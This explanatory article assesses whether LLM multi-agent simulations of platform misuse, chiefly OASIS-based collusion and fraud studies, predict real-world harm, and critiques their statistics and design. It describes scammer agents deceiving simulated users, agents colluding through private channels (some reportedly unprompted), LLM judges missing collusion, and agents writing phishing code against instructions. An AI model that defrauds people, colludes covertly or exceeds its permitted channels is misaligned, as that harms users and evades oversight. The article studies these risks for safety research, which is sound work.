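# Do multi-agent simulations of AI misuse predict what happens on real platforms?

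## What are these simulations, and what is external validity?

A misuse simulation is a working model of an online platform, usually a social network or a marketplace. A large language model (LLM), the kind of AI system behind chatbots, runs each account. Researchers give most accounts (the benign agents) an ordinary personality and a small share (the malicious agents) a harmful goal, such as persuading other users to send them money. The accounts post, comment and message one another for a set number of rounds, and the researchers then count the fraud or misinformation.

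Social scientists used agent-based models long before LLMs existed. In these models, many simple programmed individuals interact, and researchers study how the group behaves as a result. The individuals followed fixed rules, often a threshold, such as reposting a rumour once five neighbours have. An LLM can read the rumour and write a reply. This is a big change for simulating fraud, because much of a scam consists of what people write to each other.

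Researchers use simulations because it would be unethical to run a scam on unsuspecting users to see how many pay. *SandboxSocial* (Puelma Touzel, Sarangi and colleagues) describes how this puts researchers at a disadvantage, since they can't ethically test defences on a real platform, while bad actors can test their methods there. Platforms also seldom share the records that might substitute for an experiment. *OASIS* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) cites platform constraints and privacy among the reasons for generating most of its users artificially.

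### One time step on a simulated platform

An LLM by itself takes in text and returns text. It becomes an LLM agent when software gives it a memory, tools and a way to act, so that it can carry out a task on its own. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Gradient Institute in Australia, gives roughly this definition. On a simulated platform, the software is simple. It builds a prompt from the agent's persona, its memory, the posts it currently sees and a list of permitted actions. The model returns a short reason and the name of an action, the software carries out the action, and the loop repeats.

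OASIS, Yang and colleagues' simulator, runs this loop for imitations of X and Reddit with up to a million agents. Each time step represents three minutes. Two studies extend OASIS to collusion, in which agents coordinate, openly or tacitly, against the platform or its users. *When Autonomy Goes Rogue* (Ren, Xie and colleagues, 2025) covers misinformation and e-commerce, and *When AI Agents Collude Online* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) covers financial fraud.

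Suppose a malicious agent has just posted an offer of easy work from home, with a small fee to register. In the simulator's database the post is one row, with an author, a text, a time and a count of likes and dislikes. The recommender, the algorithm that decides which posts each account sees, scores it for every account. For posts from strangers in the X version, Yang and colleagues use this formula:

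score = R × F × S

R is recency, ln((271.8 − age) / 100), which is 1 for a new post and falls to 0 at an age of 171.8 on the simulator's clock. F is the author's reach, calculated as the base-1000 logarithm of the follower count plus one, with a minimum of 1. It stays at 1 until the author has about a thousand followers and reaches 2 at about a million. S is the similarity between the post and the reader's profile and recent posts. Suppose the scammer has 50 followers and S is 0.6 for a reader who wants a job. A new post scores 1 × 1 × 0.6 = 0.6. By age 100, R has fallen to 0.54 and the score to 0.32. A scammer with few followers can still reach readers by posting again and by writing for their interests.

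Next the simulator selects which accounts act. Each account has 24 probabilities of being active, one for each hour of the day, and a random draw determines whether it is active in this step. If the job-seeker's account is active and refreshes its feed, the server takes a random sample of the top-ranked posts stored for it and puts them in the prompt. The sample may or may not include the scam. The agent then picks an action, such as posting, following or muting someone. The OASIS paper lists 21 actions, while *When Autonomy Goes Rogue* counts 23. The agent can also do nothing, which the prompt describes as what a user does "most of the time". If this agent comments to ask how to register, the server writes the comment into its tables, logs the action and updates what everyone else can see, which completes the step.

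Plain OASIS has no private messages and no money, so Ren and colleagues added both for the fraud study. In the next step, the scammer sees the comment and opens a private conversation. After some rounds of building trust, the job-seeker's agent may call the transfer_money action with a recipient, an amount and a reason. The call is recorded in a database, but no real money moves. Ren and colleagues measure the outcome in two ways. The population fraud rate (R_pop) is the share of benign agents that have fallen for a fraud by the end of the run. The conversation fraud rate (R_conv) is the share of private conversations between malicious and benign agents that end in a successful fraud.

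Yang and colleagues checked their simulation against real data. They recreated 198 Twitter cascades, each the spread of a single post from user to user, and compared the first 150 minutes. The number of people reached and the widest point of the spread followed the real curves with a normalised error of around 30%. The simulated chains of reposts were too short, which they attribute to a simple recommender and thin user profiles. This is a respectable first result for reposting, but agents in the test could only like, repost, follow or do nothing, so it doesn't support claims about what happens in private chats.

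When Yang and colleagues made every agent act at every step, the simulation tracked the real cascades badly. All 110 agents in the fraud study act at every step, whereas each agent in *When Autonomy Goes Rogue* has a 2% chance of acting. Computing limits also affect this choice. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes large simulations as a trade-off between computing power, running time, the number of agents and the accuracy of each one. The biggest OASIS run took 24 high-end processors a week, even though its million ordinary agents each had only a 1% chance of acting in each of 60 steps, so the average agent acted 0.6 times and more than half never acted.

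### Agents in place of people, and agents in place of AI

A simulated account can stand for a person or for an AI agent that someone will later deploy on a real platform. Ren and colleagues make the same distinction in earlier safety research on agent societies. Some researchers use agents to imitate harmful human activity, and others study what the agents themselves might do after deployment.

For accounts that stand for people, the validity question is whether they behave like people. Yang and colleagues tested a small part of this by using agents to repeat a human experiment on Reddit-style comments, in which some comments started with one like and some with one dislike. Agents and humans behaved much the same after an initial like, but after an initial dislike the agents tended to add their own dislikes, while the humans tended to push the score back up.

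When the accounts stand for AI agents, the agent tested needs to match the one that will be deployed, rather than resemble people. Reid and colleagues advise configuring it exactly as it will run, because rewording a prompt or adding a tool can change the behaviour of the whole group and in effect creates a different agent.

In a fraud simulation by Ren and colleagues, the malicious agents stand for AI agents that a criminal might run, while the paper describes the benign agents as normal users. The fraud rate drops sharply when a stronger model plays the benign users. This finding could help people decide which AI shopping assistant to trust, if the benign accounts represent such assistants. But if they represent people, the result calls for caution because it depends on a choice of model that has no counterpart in the human population.

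### External validity and its neighbours

External validity is the degree to which a result holds outside the setting where researchers obtained it. *Validity in Music Information Research Experiments* (2023), drawing on a standard textbook by Shadish and others, gives the example of a drug that lowers blood pressure in patients in Germany. Even a flawless German trial may not show whether the drug would do the same in Mexico, where diet and working conditions differ.

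*Generalization Issues in Conjoint Experiment* (2024) summarises a framework by Egami and Hartman with four dimensions on which a result can fail to generalise: population, context, treatment and outcome. In the fraud study, the population is a hundred copies of one language model with different personas. The context is a network of 110 accounts in which each pair has a one-in-ten chance of being linked. The treatment might be allowing the malicious agents to confer privately, and the outcome is a line in a database. The target setting, meaning the real platform, population and period to which someone wants to apply the result, differs on all four.

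Adding realistic detail to a simulation doesn't necessarily close the gap between it and a real platform. Reid and colleagues note that as a simulation grows more complex, it can look more like real systems in general while becoming harder to calibrate to any particular one. Realism can also reduce control. *A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools* (2024) illustrates this trade-off with education research, where a study in a real classroom is realistic but loses students partway through, while a laboratory study is better controlled but its findings may hold in only a narrow range of contexts.

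Reid and colleagues list external validity alongside four other kinds of validity. They wrote for organisations that control all of their own agents, and they exclude adversarial settings, but the distinctions apply well enough to fraud.

| Kind of validity | Question | In a fraud simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Does the test cover the relevant cases? | Ren and colleagues include 28 types of scam, all in text; a scam that uses a cloned voice falls outside |
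| Criterion | Do the scores agree with a trusted standard? | Whether the models with the highest R_pop also take the most money in real cases |
| Construct | Does the measure capture the harm meant? | Whether a call to transfer_money is a fair stand-in for a real loss |
| External | Does the result hold in other settings? | Whether the fraud rate, or what drives it, is the same on a live platform |
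| Consequential | What happens if someone relies on the result and it is wrong? | A platform adopts a defence that worked only on simulated accounts |

A simulation can lack construct validity even before its results are compared with a real platform. R_pop counts agents rather than money, so an agent that sends five dollars counts as much as one that empties its account. Yang and colleagues concluded from the million-agent run of OASIS that misinformation was more influential than official news. They measured influence by counting later posts whose wording was similar enough to the original, which could easily include posts debunking a rumour, since these share many of its words.

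Reliability, a separate matter, is whether the same set-up gives the same result twice. With ten malicious agents running on DeepSeek-V3 and a hundred benign agents on Qwen-2.5-32B, Ren and colleagues report an R_pop of 11% in one table, 12% in another and 15% in a third, for what looks like the same experiment. With a hundred potential victims, the gap between the lowest and highest figures is four agents. Sampling error on a rate of 12% is about three points either way (more if agents influence one another), so this much variation is unsurprising. Oddly, though, R_conv is 45.8% in all three tables, when a fresh run would be expected to change both figures. Yang and colleagues repeated two of their cascades ten times each. The one without competing posts stayed fairly stable, but with 33 other posts in circulation the runs diverged, and only six of the ten ended up close together. Each run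 gives one of a range of possible outcomes, and a figure that changes from run to run can't be an accurate forecast of anything outside the simulator.

### Existence, direction and size claims

How much this matters depends on what someone wants to conclude. An existence claim is a claim that something can happen. *When Autonomy Goes Rogue*, which Ren and colleagues call a "proof-of-concept", makes such a claim at its most basic level, that LLM agents with ordinary accounts can work as a group to spread misinformation. One or two clear cases are enough to show this inside the simulator. To show it for a real platform, one would also have to establish that no obstacle there, such as an identity check, would have stopped the agents. Puelma Touzel and colleagues recommend their own simulator for similarly modest purposes. They warn against expecting it to match the real world, and suggest using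 it to gather intuitions and find plausible situations that deserve a closer look.

A direction claim is that some factor raises or lowers the harm. For example, in the same study by Ren, Xie and colleagues, malicious groups without a leader did more damage than groups that took orders from one. Establishing this takes two conditions that are alike in everything else, and enough repeats to rule out luck (they ran each experiment ten times). For the claim to hold on a real platform, the simulator's errors must also affect both conditions about equally. If simulated users are too trusting in general, both kinds of group do more damage than they would on a real platform, but the leaderless groups still do more. If simulated users are too trusting only when many different accounts press the same message in different ways, the leaderless groups gain an advantage that real users might not give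 them, and on a real platform the groups with a leader could do more damage.

Claims about size, such as how much harm there is or how much a factor adds, need the strongest external validity. In the fraud study, letting the malicious agents confer in private raised R_pop from 17% to 41%. This 24-point gap is far wider than the four-point drift between tables, so the direction of the effect looks reliable within the simulator. Suppose that real people fall for these scams half as often as the simulated ones, whether or not the scammers confer. The rates become 8.5% and 20.5%. Collusion still multiplies the fraud by 2.4, but the gap shrinks to 12 points, and a forecast of 41% would be twice the real rate. This example has only one error, which affects both conditions equally. A real forecast would also need the right share of malicious accounts, amount of contact between scammers and victims,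 and length of run, and an error in any of them can change the size of the effect without changing its direction. For the same reason, Egami and Hartman's framework uses one procedure to generalise the sign of an effect and another to generalise its size.

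## What did the main collusion simulations find?

Two overlapping teams, mostly in Shanghai, ran the collusion studies that extend OASIS. In *When Autonomy Goes Rogue*, Ren and colleagues compared malicious groups with and without a leader on a platform of a thousand accounts. For the fraud study, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, Ren and colleagues used a smaller platform. They tried 17 model set-ups as the scammers and tested what happens when the scammers can confer in private.

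### A thousand accounts, with and without a leader

The thousand-account study has 900 benign agents and 100 malicious ones, and most of its runs use Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. Each agent has a gender, an age between 18 and 65 and a personality described by the Big Five traits. Each agent has a 2% chance of acting in any step, so an average step involves 18 benign agents and two malicious ones.

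In the misinformation runs, the malicious agents start with false news items, such as a story about circuit boards for 5G towers with "COV-19" printed on them. Ren and colleagues measure the harm by counting only the likes, reposts and favourable comments that benign users give malicious users' posts, so the malicious group can't raise its score by reacting to its own posts.

In the e-commerce runs, the accounts are buyers and sellers. Malicious buyers are prompted to give malicious sellers' goods high scores and other sellers' goods low ones. One malicious buyer bought baby toys from an honest seller with a rating above four stars, then gave the toys one star and wrote that they weren't safe. The measures of harm are the malicious sellers' sales, revenue and profit.

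With centralised coordination, a leader agent checks how the group's posts are doing, chooses sub-tasks, such as boosting a false story that has few likes, and broadcasts them to the members who are active at the time. With decentralised coordination, there is no leader, and each agent decides for itself whether to like, repost or comment. It can tell which posts in its feed its partners wrote or have already engaged with. In an example from the paper, a few agents upvote a false post and comment that a lot of people think it is true, which makes the post look widely believed to an honest reader.

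The malicious agents also learn during the simulation. After acting, an agent receives a list of its recent actions and the changes in likes, reposts and comments on the posts it dealt with. It then writes at most five general lessons, which Ren and colleagues call reflections. The software adds these to the agent's next prompt, along with its partners' reflections and a summary of how the group is doing. This changes the agent's prompt but not the underlying model. One agent made vague observations about itself early in the run, but by step 70 it was making precise adjustments, such as changing its posting time or emotional tone.

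The leaderless groups did better on every measure. Their false posts drew more likes, reposts and favourable comments, and their sellers sold more and made more profit. The misinformation result also held when Ren and colleagues switched to another small model, LLaMA3.1-8B. They present these results as curves with 95% confidence intervals and don't put a number on the gap, so the study is evidence that leaderless groups did better, but not of how much better.

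Ren and colleagues explain the result by arguing that agents without a leader try more varied things and explore the platform more thoroughly, while agents under one leader end up behaving alike, which limits how far their posts spread. This is plausible, but they didn't test it directly, for example by having a leader assign more varied tasks. Their other experiments only partly support it. Harm fell when they removed the agents' reflections, and also when each agent kept its own reflections but could no longer read its partners'. Sharing lessons should make agents more alike, as Ren and colleagues predict elsewhere in the paper, so if variety were all that mattered, cutting off the sharing should have increased harm. A better explanation may be that a group does well when its members experiment separately and then pool what they learn.

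There are at least two other explanations. One is that the leaders were bad at leading. Both models are small, and a weak model may do more damage to its own side when it plans for a hundred accounts than when it plans for one. The other is the low activity rate. A leader's obvious advantage is getting many accounts to do the same thing at once, but with only two malicious accounts active in an average step, the leader had few to coordinate. The result might be reversed if a capable model were in charge and most of the group's accounts were online.

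### From public post to payment

In the fraud study, 100 benign agents run on Qwen-2.5-32B and ten malicious agents run on the model being tested. Ren and colleagues took 28 types of scam from a Stanford taxonomy that includes lottery scams, bogus charities, romance scams and demands for debts that don't exist. DeepSeek-V3 wrote 11,900 posts based on these types. Each run starts with 140 of the posts, divided at random among the malicious agents. Because every model starts with posts from the same source, differences between models come from what they do next.

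Like the fake job offer described earlier, the frauds start with a public hook, build trust in private, and then ask for payment. The scammer may first pick out a user who looks vulnerable, and accomplices may back up the story in public. The request may come with invented urgency or a fake endorsement from an authority. Asking for money too early can make a fraud fail. In one attempt, the scammer asked while the target was still suspicious, and the target stayed suspicious to the end.

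The counts for DeepSeek-V3 illustrate how R_conv (frauds per private conversation) and R_pop (victims per benign agent) are calculated. Ten users heard privately from one scammer, four from two and two from three, which makes 10 + 8 + 6 = 24 pairs of a scammer and a user. If each pair had one conversation and 11 of those conversations ended in fraud, R_conv is 11/24, or 45.8%, which matches the published figure. If the 11 victims were all different users, R_pop is 11/100, or 11%, which also matches.

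The table shows some of the results. The intervals in the third column come from a standard formula for the uncertainty in a percentage, not from the paper.

| Model playing the scammers | R_pop | 95% interval for R_pop | R_conv |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41% | 32–51% | 60.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 17% | 11–26% | 64.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet (without extended reasoning) | 17% | 11–26% | 76.5% |
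| DeepSeek-V3 | 11% | 6–19% | 45.8% |
| o4-mini | 6% | 3–12% | 44.4% |
| GPT-4o | 4% | 2–10% | 11.1% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 2% | 1–7% | 0.0% |

The newest of these models dates from May 2025, so the rates describe systems that are now several generations old.

### Similar persuasion, very different numbers of victims

Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 succeed in about the same share of their private conversations, but DeepSeek-R1 defrauds more than twice as many users. This is because R_conv covers only users who are already in a conversation with a scammer, while R_pop also depends on how many users get that far. DeepSeek-R1's scammers had private contact with 75 of the 100 benign users. Ren and colleagues don't report this number for Claude, but if each of its 17 victims paid once, a 64% success rate implies only about 27 conversations.

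DeepSeek-R1 agents reach so many people largely because they post and comment so often. The ten agents wrote 396 posts and 1,548 comments, compared with 204 posts and 193 comments for GPT-4o. Every agent in the study acts at every step, but it can take several actions per turn, so some models can be much more active than others. According to Ren and colleagues, this activity keeps giving the scam posts new timestamps, so the recommender keeps showing them.

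Posting a lot wasn't enough to defraud many users. Qwen-2.5-72B wrote 534 posts, more than DeepSeek-R1, and defrauded two users. This may be because it often repeated itself and drifted off task. A judge model reviewed samples of each model's behaviour and found that Qwen repeated steps it had already completed in 87% of its samples, against 70% for GPT-4o and 9% for DeepSeek-R1. Qwen drifted away from the task in 61%, against 15% for DeepSeek-R1. The exact percentages are unreliable because there were only 20 to 33 samples per model and the judge was itself an LLM, but a gap between 87% and 9% is unlikely to be due to chance.

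R_pop also leaves out repeat losses. DeepSeek-R1's contact counts add up to at least 147 scammer-user pairs. If 60.2% of those ended in fraud, there were at least 88 successful frauds among 41 victims, an average of more than two each. This isn't absurd, since real fraudsters are known to go back to people who have already paid.

### Private coordination switched on and off

For their central comparison, Ren and colleagues ran the DeepSeek-R1 scammers twice, once with and once without the ability to share information and agree on strategy in private. They describe the settings as otherwise identical.

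| | R_pop | R_conv |
|---|---|---|
| With private coordination | 41.0% | 60.2% |
| Without private coordination | 17.0% | 35.0% |

Ren and colleagues say on their conference poster that collusion "doubles population impact", which slightly understates the increase, a factor of 2.4. The scammers became more persuasive, since R_conv rose by a factor of 1.7. The rest of the increase must come from reaching more users or from several scammers targeting the same user.

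It isn't quite clear what the lower figure, 17%, represents. Malicious agents in this study can recognise their accomplices' public posts, and Ren and colleagues mention switching off only the private sharing. If the scammers could still find and support one another's posts in public, then 17% is the rate for a group that coordinates tacitly, and ten scammers who knew nothing of each other might do worse. The comparison would then understate the overall effect of collusion, although it would still correctly measure the effect of private coordination.

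The poster also claims that LLM agents "can spontaneously collude in financial fraud", but the design doesn't support this very well. The prompt tells each scammer that it belongs to a malicious group and how many partners it has. It also includes the group's progress and the other members' reflections. The agents choose for themselves whether and how to help a partner, but they don't come up with the idea of forming a criminal group on their own.

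Ren and colleagues measured how much the scammers worked together by counting the accomplices who commented on each post. Even in the most successful group, DeepSeek-R1's scammers, only 15.4% of posts had a comment from at least one other scammer, and 2.2% had comments from four or more. For DeepSeek-V3's scammers, the figures were about 9% and zero.

With DeepSeek-R1, 41% of users heard privately from at least two scammers, and with DeepSeek-V3 only 6% did. The paper describes these as percentages of contacted victims, but its percentages add up to 100 only if uncontacted users are included, so they must be percentages of all benign users. Among users who had any private contact, 41 out of 75 (55%) heard from at least two scammers with DeepSeek-R1, and 6 out of 16 (38%) did with DeepSeek-V3. With only 16 users in the second group, this difference could easily be chance.

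Ren and colleagues take the higher count as a sign that DeepSeek-R1 colludes more, but the count mainly reflects how many messages each model sends. When scammers send a lot of messages, two of them will often approach the same user without having planned it. If DeepSeek-R1's ten scammers had chosen the targets of their 147 approaches independently and at random, about 44 of the 100 users would have heard from two or more of them, slightly more than the 41 who actually did. With DeepSeek-V3's 24 approaches, chance would produce about two such users, and there were six. If anything, DeepSeek-V3's scammers converged on the same people more than chance would predict. The same count with private coordination switched off would be more informative, but Ren and colleagues don't report one.

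The conversations themselves are better evidence of teamwork. In one example, a DeepSeek-R1 agent took charge in private and told its accomplices to play relatives or officials, to make the story more believable or more urgent. The others proposed their own tactics and opened conversations with new targets. Ren and colleagues give this as an illustration and don't say how often it happened. Still, it doesn't fit well with the finding that leaderless groups do more harm. A more capable model, free to organise itself, took the lead, and its group was the most successful in the study. This is some support for the suspicion that small models make poor leaders.

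### How firm are the numbers?

With 100 benign agents, one more victim adds one percentage point to R_pop. The uncertainty this creates can be worked out with a Wilson interval, a formula that behaves well when counts are small:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed share, n is the number of agents, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For 11 victims among 100 agents, the interval is about 6% to 19%, which is the range of underlying fraud rates that fit that count reasonably well.

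The true interval is probably wider than this, because the formula treats the 100 agents as independent. They all face the same ten scammers, read one another's posts, and can warn others after losing money, so one persuasive scammer or one early warning can change the result for many users. Only repeated runs would show how much wider the interval should be. The thousand-account study ran each experiment ten times. Ren and colleagues give no error bars for the fraud rates, and they mention ten independent runs only for a monitor that bans suspicious accounts.

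Most of the model ranking is uncertain. DeepSeek-R1 differs clearly from every other model, and the two Claude models, at 17%, are probably worse than GPT-4o at 4%. But the gaps between the Claude models and DeepSeek-V3 (11%), between DeepSeek-V3 and o4-mini (6%), and between o4-mini and Qwen (2%) could be due to chance. The R_conv figures are even less certain because their denominators are small. If DeepSeek-V3's 45.8% is 11 of 24 conversations, its confidence interval runs from about 28% to 65%, which includes the figures for DeepSeek-R1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o4-mini.

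It's doubtful whether the lowest scores in the ranking measure the scammers' skill at all. Six of the 17 set-ups have an R_conv of zero but an R_pop of between 2% and 4%. By the definitions, this means some users were defrauded even though no scammer had succeeded in a private conversation. Perhaps they paid in response to a public post, but Ren and colleagues don't explain it. GPT-4o's R_pop of 4% may therefore be little more than the background level.

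This also weakens the claim that fraud performance "correlates strongly with general capability". Across the 17 set-ups, the correlation between R_pop and the capability scores in the paper's appendix is moderate, at about 0.54. Weak models are consistently bad at fraud, but results for strong models vary widely. o4-mini has the highest capability score but an R_pop of only 6%. Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1 have about the same capability score, but Gemini 2.5 Flash defrauds 5% of users and DeepSeek-R1 defrauds 41%. A platform couldn't use a model's general test scores to predict how much fraud the model would commit.

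Some figures also differ between tables. DeepSeek-V3's R_pop, for example, ranges from 11% to 15%, while its R_conv stays at 45.8%. Differences in run length may explain part of the spread, since another table, on the effect of population size, shows 13% after 50 steps and 18% after 100. The contact counts suggest why R_conv stays constant. They yield 45.8% only with 11 successes, and they can hardly belong to a run with 15 victims, since the scammers contacted just 16 users and nearly all of them would have had to pay. Ren and colleagues probably took the 45.8% from the run with 11 victims and carried it over into the other tables. If so, comparisons that start from "15% and 45.8%" combine figures from two different runs.

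The mismatch for Claude 4 Sonnet is more consequential. Its R_pop is 17% in the main table, but the appendix gives it a safety score of 0.89, which implies a fraud rate of 11% because the safety score is defined as one minus R_pop. Claude 4 Sonnet ties for second place if the rate is 17%, but ties with DeepSeek-V3 if it is 11%. Qwen-2.5-7B has a smaller mismatch, with 2% in one place and 1% in the other.

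In the introduction to the thousand-account study, Ren and colleagues write that adding a single malicious agent reduces misinformation and that the harm appears only with larger groups. Their results section describes a steady rise from one agent to a hundred. Both statements could be true if misinformation falls when the first agent is added and rises after that. But the study measures harm by engagement with malicious users' posts, which would be zero with no malicious users and so couldn't fall when the first one arrives. The claim about a single agent must rest on some other measure, which Ren and colleagues don't identify.

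The effect of private coordination is much better supported. If the agents were independent, the 95% interval for the 24-point gap would run from about 12 to 36 points. For that interval to reach zero, the agents would have to influence one another so strongly that 100 of them carried only as much information as about 26 independent ones. That is possible in a network with ten scammers, but DeepSeek-V3's results differ by at most seven points, even when the length of the run changes, and so show no sign of variation that large. R_conv moves in the same direction, from 35.0% to 60.2%.

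The main gap in the evidence is that only one model, DeepSeek-R1, was tested both with and without private coordination. It was the best of the 17 models at fraud and, judging by the failure analysis, among the best at keeping to a plan. DeepSeek-V3's scammers could also confer in private, and they defrauded between 11% and 18% of users, about as many as DeepSeek-R1's did without conferring. A private channel may do little for agents that can't use it well. Private coordination substantially increased fraud by a capable model against users simulated by Qwen-2.5-32B, but it is unknown whether it would multiply fraud by 2.4 for any other pair of scammer and user models.

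### Follow-up work in 2026

No one seems to have published an independent replication of either study yet. But several teams have studied collusion among LLM agents in other settings, and their results bear on whether a private channel is enough to produce it.

The closest study is *Colosseum* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026). Its agents share a legitimate task, set up as a distributed constraint optimisation problem, in which each agent controls some of the decisions and a formula scores the combined result. Some agents may form a coalition and pursue their own aim at the group's expense. *Colosseum* measures the damage as regret, the difference between the group's score and the best score that full cooperation could have reached. The fraud study can compare one group of scammers with another, but it has no known optimum to measure them against.

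In slides from a *Cooperative AI seminar*, one of the Colosseum researchers reports that several off-the-shelf models colluded as soon as they had a secret channel, even though no prompt told them to. This is closer to spontaneous collusion than anything in the fraud study, where the prompt assigns each scammer to a gang. The researcher also reports that some LLM judges, including Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1-mini, couldn't accurately identify the collusion that showed up in the regret scores. That is a reason for caution about the fraud study's failure analysis, which relied on an LLM judge without a measure like regret to check it.

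*Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* studies workflows in which agents compete for shared resources, such as computing power or market share, or pass work along a chain. The paper reports that collusion-like coordination occurred too often across repeated trials to be considered a rare accident. The fraud study's on/off comparison lacks repeated trials, so this finding is useful support for the idea that agents will coordinate when they have the chance. But none of these agents were trying to take money from strangers, so the results can't confirm that coordination makes scammers more successful and can't be used to check the 24-point gap.

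## What does limiting agents to ordinary platform channels change?

In both collusion studies that extend OASIS, malicious agents are supposed to do only what any account can do, such as posting, commenting, liking, following and, in the fraud study, sending private messages. These limits rule out some easy ways of cheating. They also take away resources that real fraudsters have, though the simulated platform lacks most of the obstacles they face.

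### The limits and the reasons for them

In the thousand-account study, Ren and colleagues let malicious agents reach other users only through the platform's standard means of communication, so they can't alter another agent's prompt. An LLM agent largely follows its prompt, so a scammer who could rewrite a victim's prompt would instruct the victim to pay. The fraud rate would then measure a software vulnerability rather than the scammer's ability to persuade. Other researchers study attacks that tamper with prompts or hide messages in innocent-looking text, but those results are mostly about the security of agent software.

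For a similar reason, the agents are not allowed to control the recommender. Ordinary accounts can't decide what appears in strangers' feeds, and a group that could would have little need to coordinate its likes.

Malicious agents also can't behave in ways that would make them "trivially detectable", such as acting far more often than other accounts. A group that floods the platform with posts might do very well in a simulation without moderators, but a real platform would probably remove it quickly. In the fraud study, Ren and colleagues apply this limit by giving malicious and benign agents turns equally often.

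According to both studies, malicious agents have the same view of the platform as other users. They can't see the moderation rules or the recommender's settings, so they have to infer what they can from how their posts perform. The studies therefore cover misuse by outsiders, not by insiders such as a corrupt employee.

The fraud study also excludes tools and any action outside the platform. Ren and colleagues justify all their limits as a way to match real fraud, but that isn't convincing here, because real fraud often moves off the platform. A better reason is practical. The simulation has no web, telephone network or bank, and someone would have to build each of these before an agent could use it.

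### Where the prompts depart from the limits

Both papers print their prompts, and these give malicious agents more than the stated limits suggest.

| What malicious agents get | Study | Would a real group have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition of accomplices' posts | Both | Yes, whoever runs the accounts knows which ones they are |
| A group memory and partners' reflections | Both | Yes, in a group chat or shared file, though people would update it less reliably |
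| Three factors that the recommender favours | Both | Mostly, from published accounts and from experience |
| A list of users who have already paid | Fraud | Yes |
| An action for writing a plan | Thousand accounts | Yes, and so would ordinary users |
| An action for searching for users | Thousand accounts | Yes, and so would ordinary users |

The fraud paper says that scammers can recognise accomplices' posts, and presents this as an exception to the rule about equal views. The other items appear only in the descriptions of the agents' software or in the prompts. In the misinformation runs, for example, the group memory lists the like, repost, comment and view counts of the group's posts. The view counts, which the feed in the printed example doesn't show, let a malicious agent tell that six people saw a post and ignored it, which helps it decide what to promote.

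Most of this is realistic for a group with one operator. A criminal running ten AI agents could easily store their results in one database and feed them back into every prompt. The same setup would be less realistic for ten agents with different owners, because the owners would first have to find one another and agree to share.

The information about the recommender is a borderline case. The malicious agents are told in their prompts that it favours recent posts, posts that match a user's interests, and posts from accounts the user follows. Under the rules of the thousand-account study, malicious agents should learn such things only through the same interface as everyone else, and the benign agents aren't told them. But a real group could easily find them out, because X published an account of its recommender in 2023, which Ren and colleagues cite as the model for theirs. The prompts don't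 include the simulated recommender's preference for authors with many followers. Even so, the three factors they do include cover an unrealistically large share of how it works. A real recommender weighs many more signals and its owners keep changing it, so a scammer who knew these three factors would know much less about it.

Only the malicious agents can plan and search, which is unrealistic because any real account holder can do both. A person who gets an odd message from a stranger can search for the sender's name, and many would. Benign agents also get no reflections in either study, so only the malicious agents have a routine for learning from their mistakes.

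In the fraud study, benign agents can take 13 actions and scammers can take seven. But three of the benign agents' extra actions expose them to harm: sending money, clicking a link and handing over personal information. The list has no action for blocking or reporting anyone, although OASIS itself lets accounts mute one another. In one logged example, a benign agent decided that a message was a scam and called a function named block_user, which isn't on the list. Either the printed list is incomplete or the agent called a function that the platform didn't offer. If real users can block a scammer and simulated users can't, the simulation overstates the harm.

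The limit on activity is also looser than it sounds, because agents in the fraud study can take several actions per turn. Each of DeepSeek-R1's ten scammers wrote about 194 posts and comments, compared with about 40 for each of GPT-4o's. If a step represents three minutes, as in OASIS, a run of 100 steps covers five hours, and each DeepSeek-R1 scammer posted or commented about every minute and a half, which many platforms would notice. The prompts may further widen the gap between scammers and benign users. The benign agents' prompt describes doing nothing as what they do most of the time, while the scammers' printed action list omits that option, although it appears in an example of a full prompt.

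### Missing resources and missing obstacles

In both studies, each malicious agent has a single account, whereas a real operator can run many and replace those that the platform removes. There is some evidence that the number of accounts matters. Ren and colleagues found that the same number of malicious interactions spread more misinformation when divided among many accounts than when they all came from one, although the gain per account shrank as the group grew.

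Real fraudsters can also set up fake shops and fake banks, pay for advertising, and buy or steal accounts that already have followers. A request for money from a friend's stolen account is likely to be more convincing than the same request from a stranger. The simulations include none of this, which would tend to make them understate the harm.

The ban on tools limits what some of the agents can do. Ren and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1's agents sometimes wrote code for phishing websites, which imitate a trusted site to collect passwords or payments, despite instructions to produce only text. The code was useless in the simulation because the agents had nowhere to host it. A deployed agent might have web hosting, and agents left their permitted channels in the 2026 hacking incident at Hugging Face.

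But real platforms and banks put obstacles in a scammer's way, often called frictions, such as identity checks at registration, limits on how many messages an account can send, low reach for new accounts, and checks on payments. Ren and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that they haven't fully accounted for platform governance or regulation. Leaving out these frictions inflates the simulated harm.

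The missing penalty for new accounts is easy to see in the set-up. In Yang and colleagues' scoring formula, an author's reach has a minimum value that applies to everyone with fewer than about a thousand followers, so a scam account created this morning ranks level with an ordinary user of ten years' standing. The scammers don't start as strangers either. Both studies link each pair of accounts with a probability of 0.1. If this includes the malicious accounts, as the descriptions imply, the chance that a given user in the fraud study starts out linked to at least one of the ten scammers is

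1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 0.65

About 65 of the 100 potential victims have a scammer in their network before anyone posts. In the thousand-account study, a malicious agent starts with about 90 links to benign users. A real fraudster would have to earn, buy or steal those connections.

Payments are just as easy. The transfer_money action has no waiting period, no call from the bank and no way to get the money back. An exception is the marketplace version of the thousand-account study, which includes one realistic obstacle by letting an account review only products it has bought.

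Neither study switches these frictions on and off, so their effects have to come from measurements on real platforms, such as how many automated accounts get through registration, how long they last and how many strangers they can contact in a day. The fraud study does contain one result that gives a rough idea of what a limit on messages could do. Ren and colleagues report how often conversations led to fraud at different lengths:

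| Length of conversation | Scammers run on DeepSeek-R1 | Scammers run on Claude 4 Sonnet (without extended reasoning) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 rounds | 10.8% | 10.2% |
| 10 rounds | 26.5% | 25.5% |
| 20 rounds | 37.3% | 45.9% |
| 30 rounds | 43.3% | 45.9% |
| 40 rounds | 60.2% | 76.5% |

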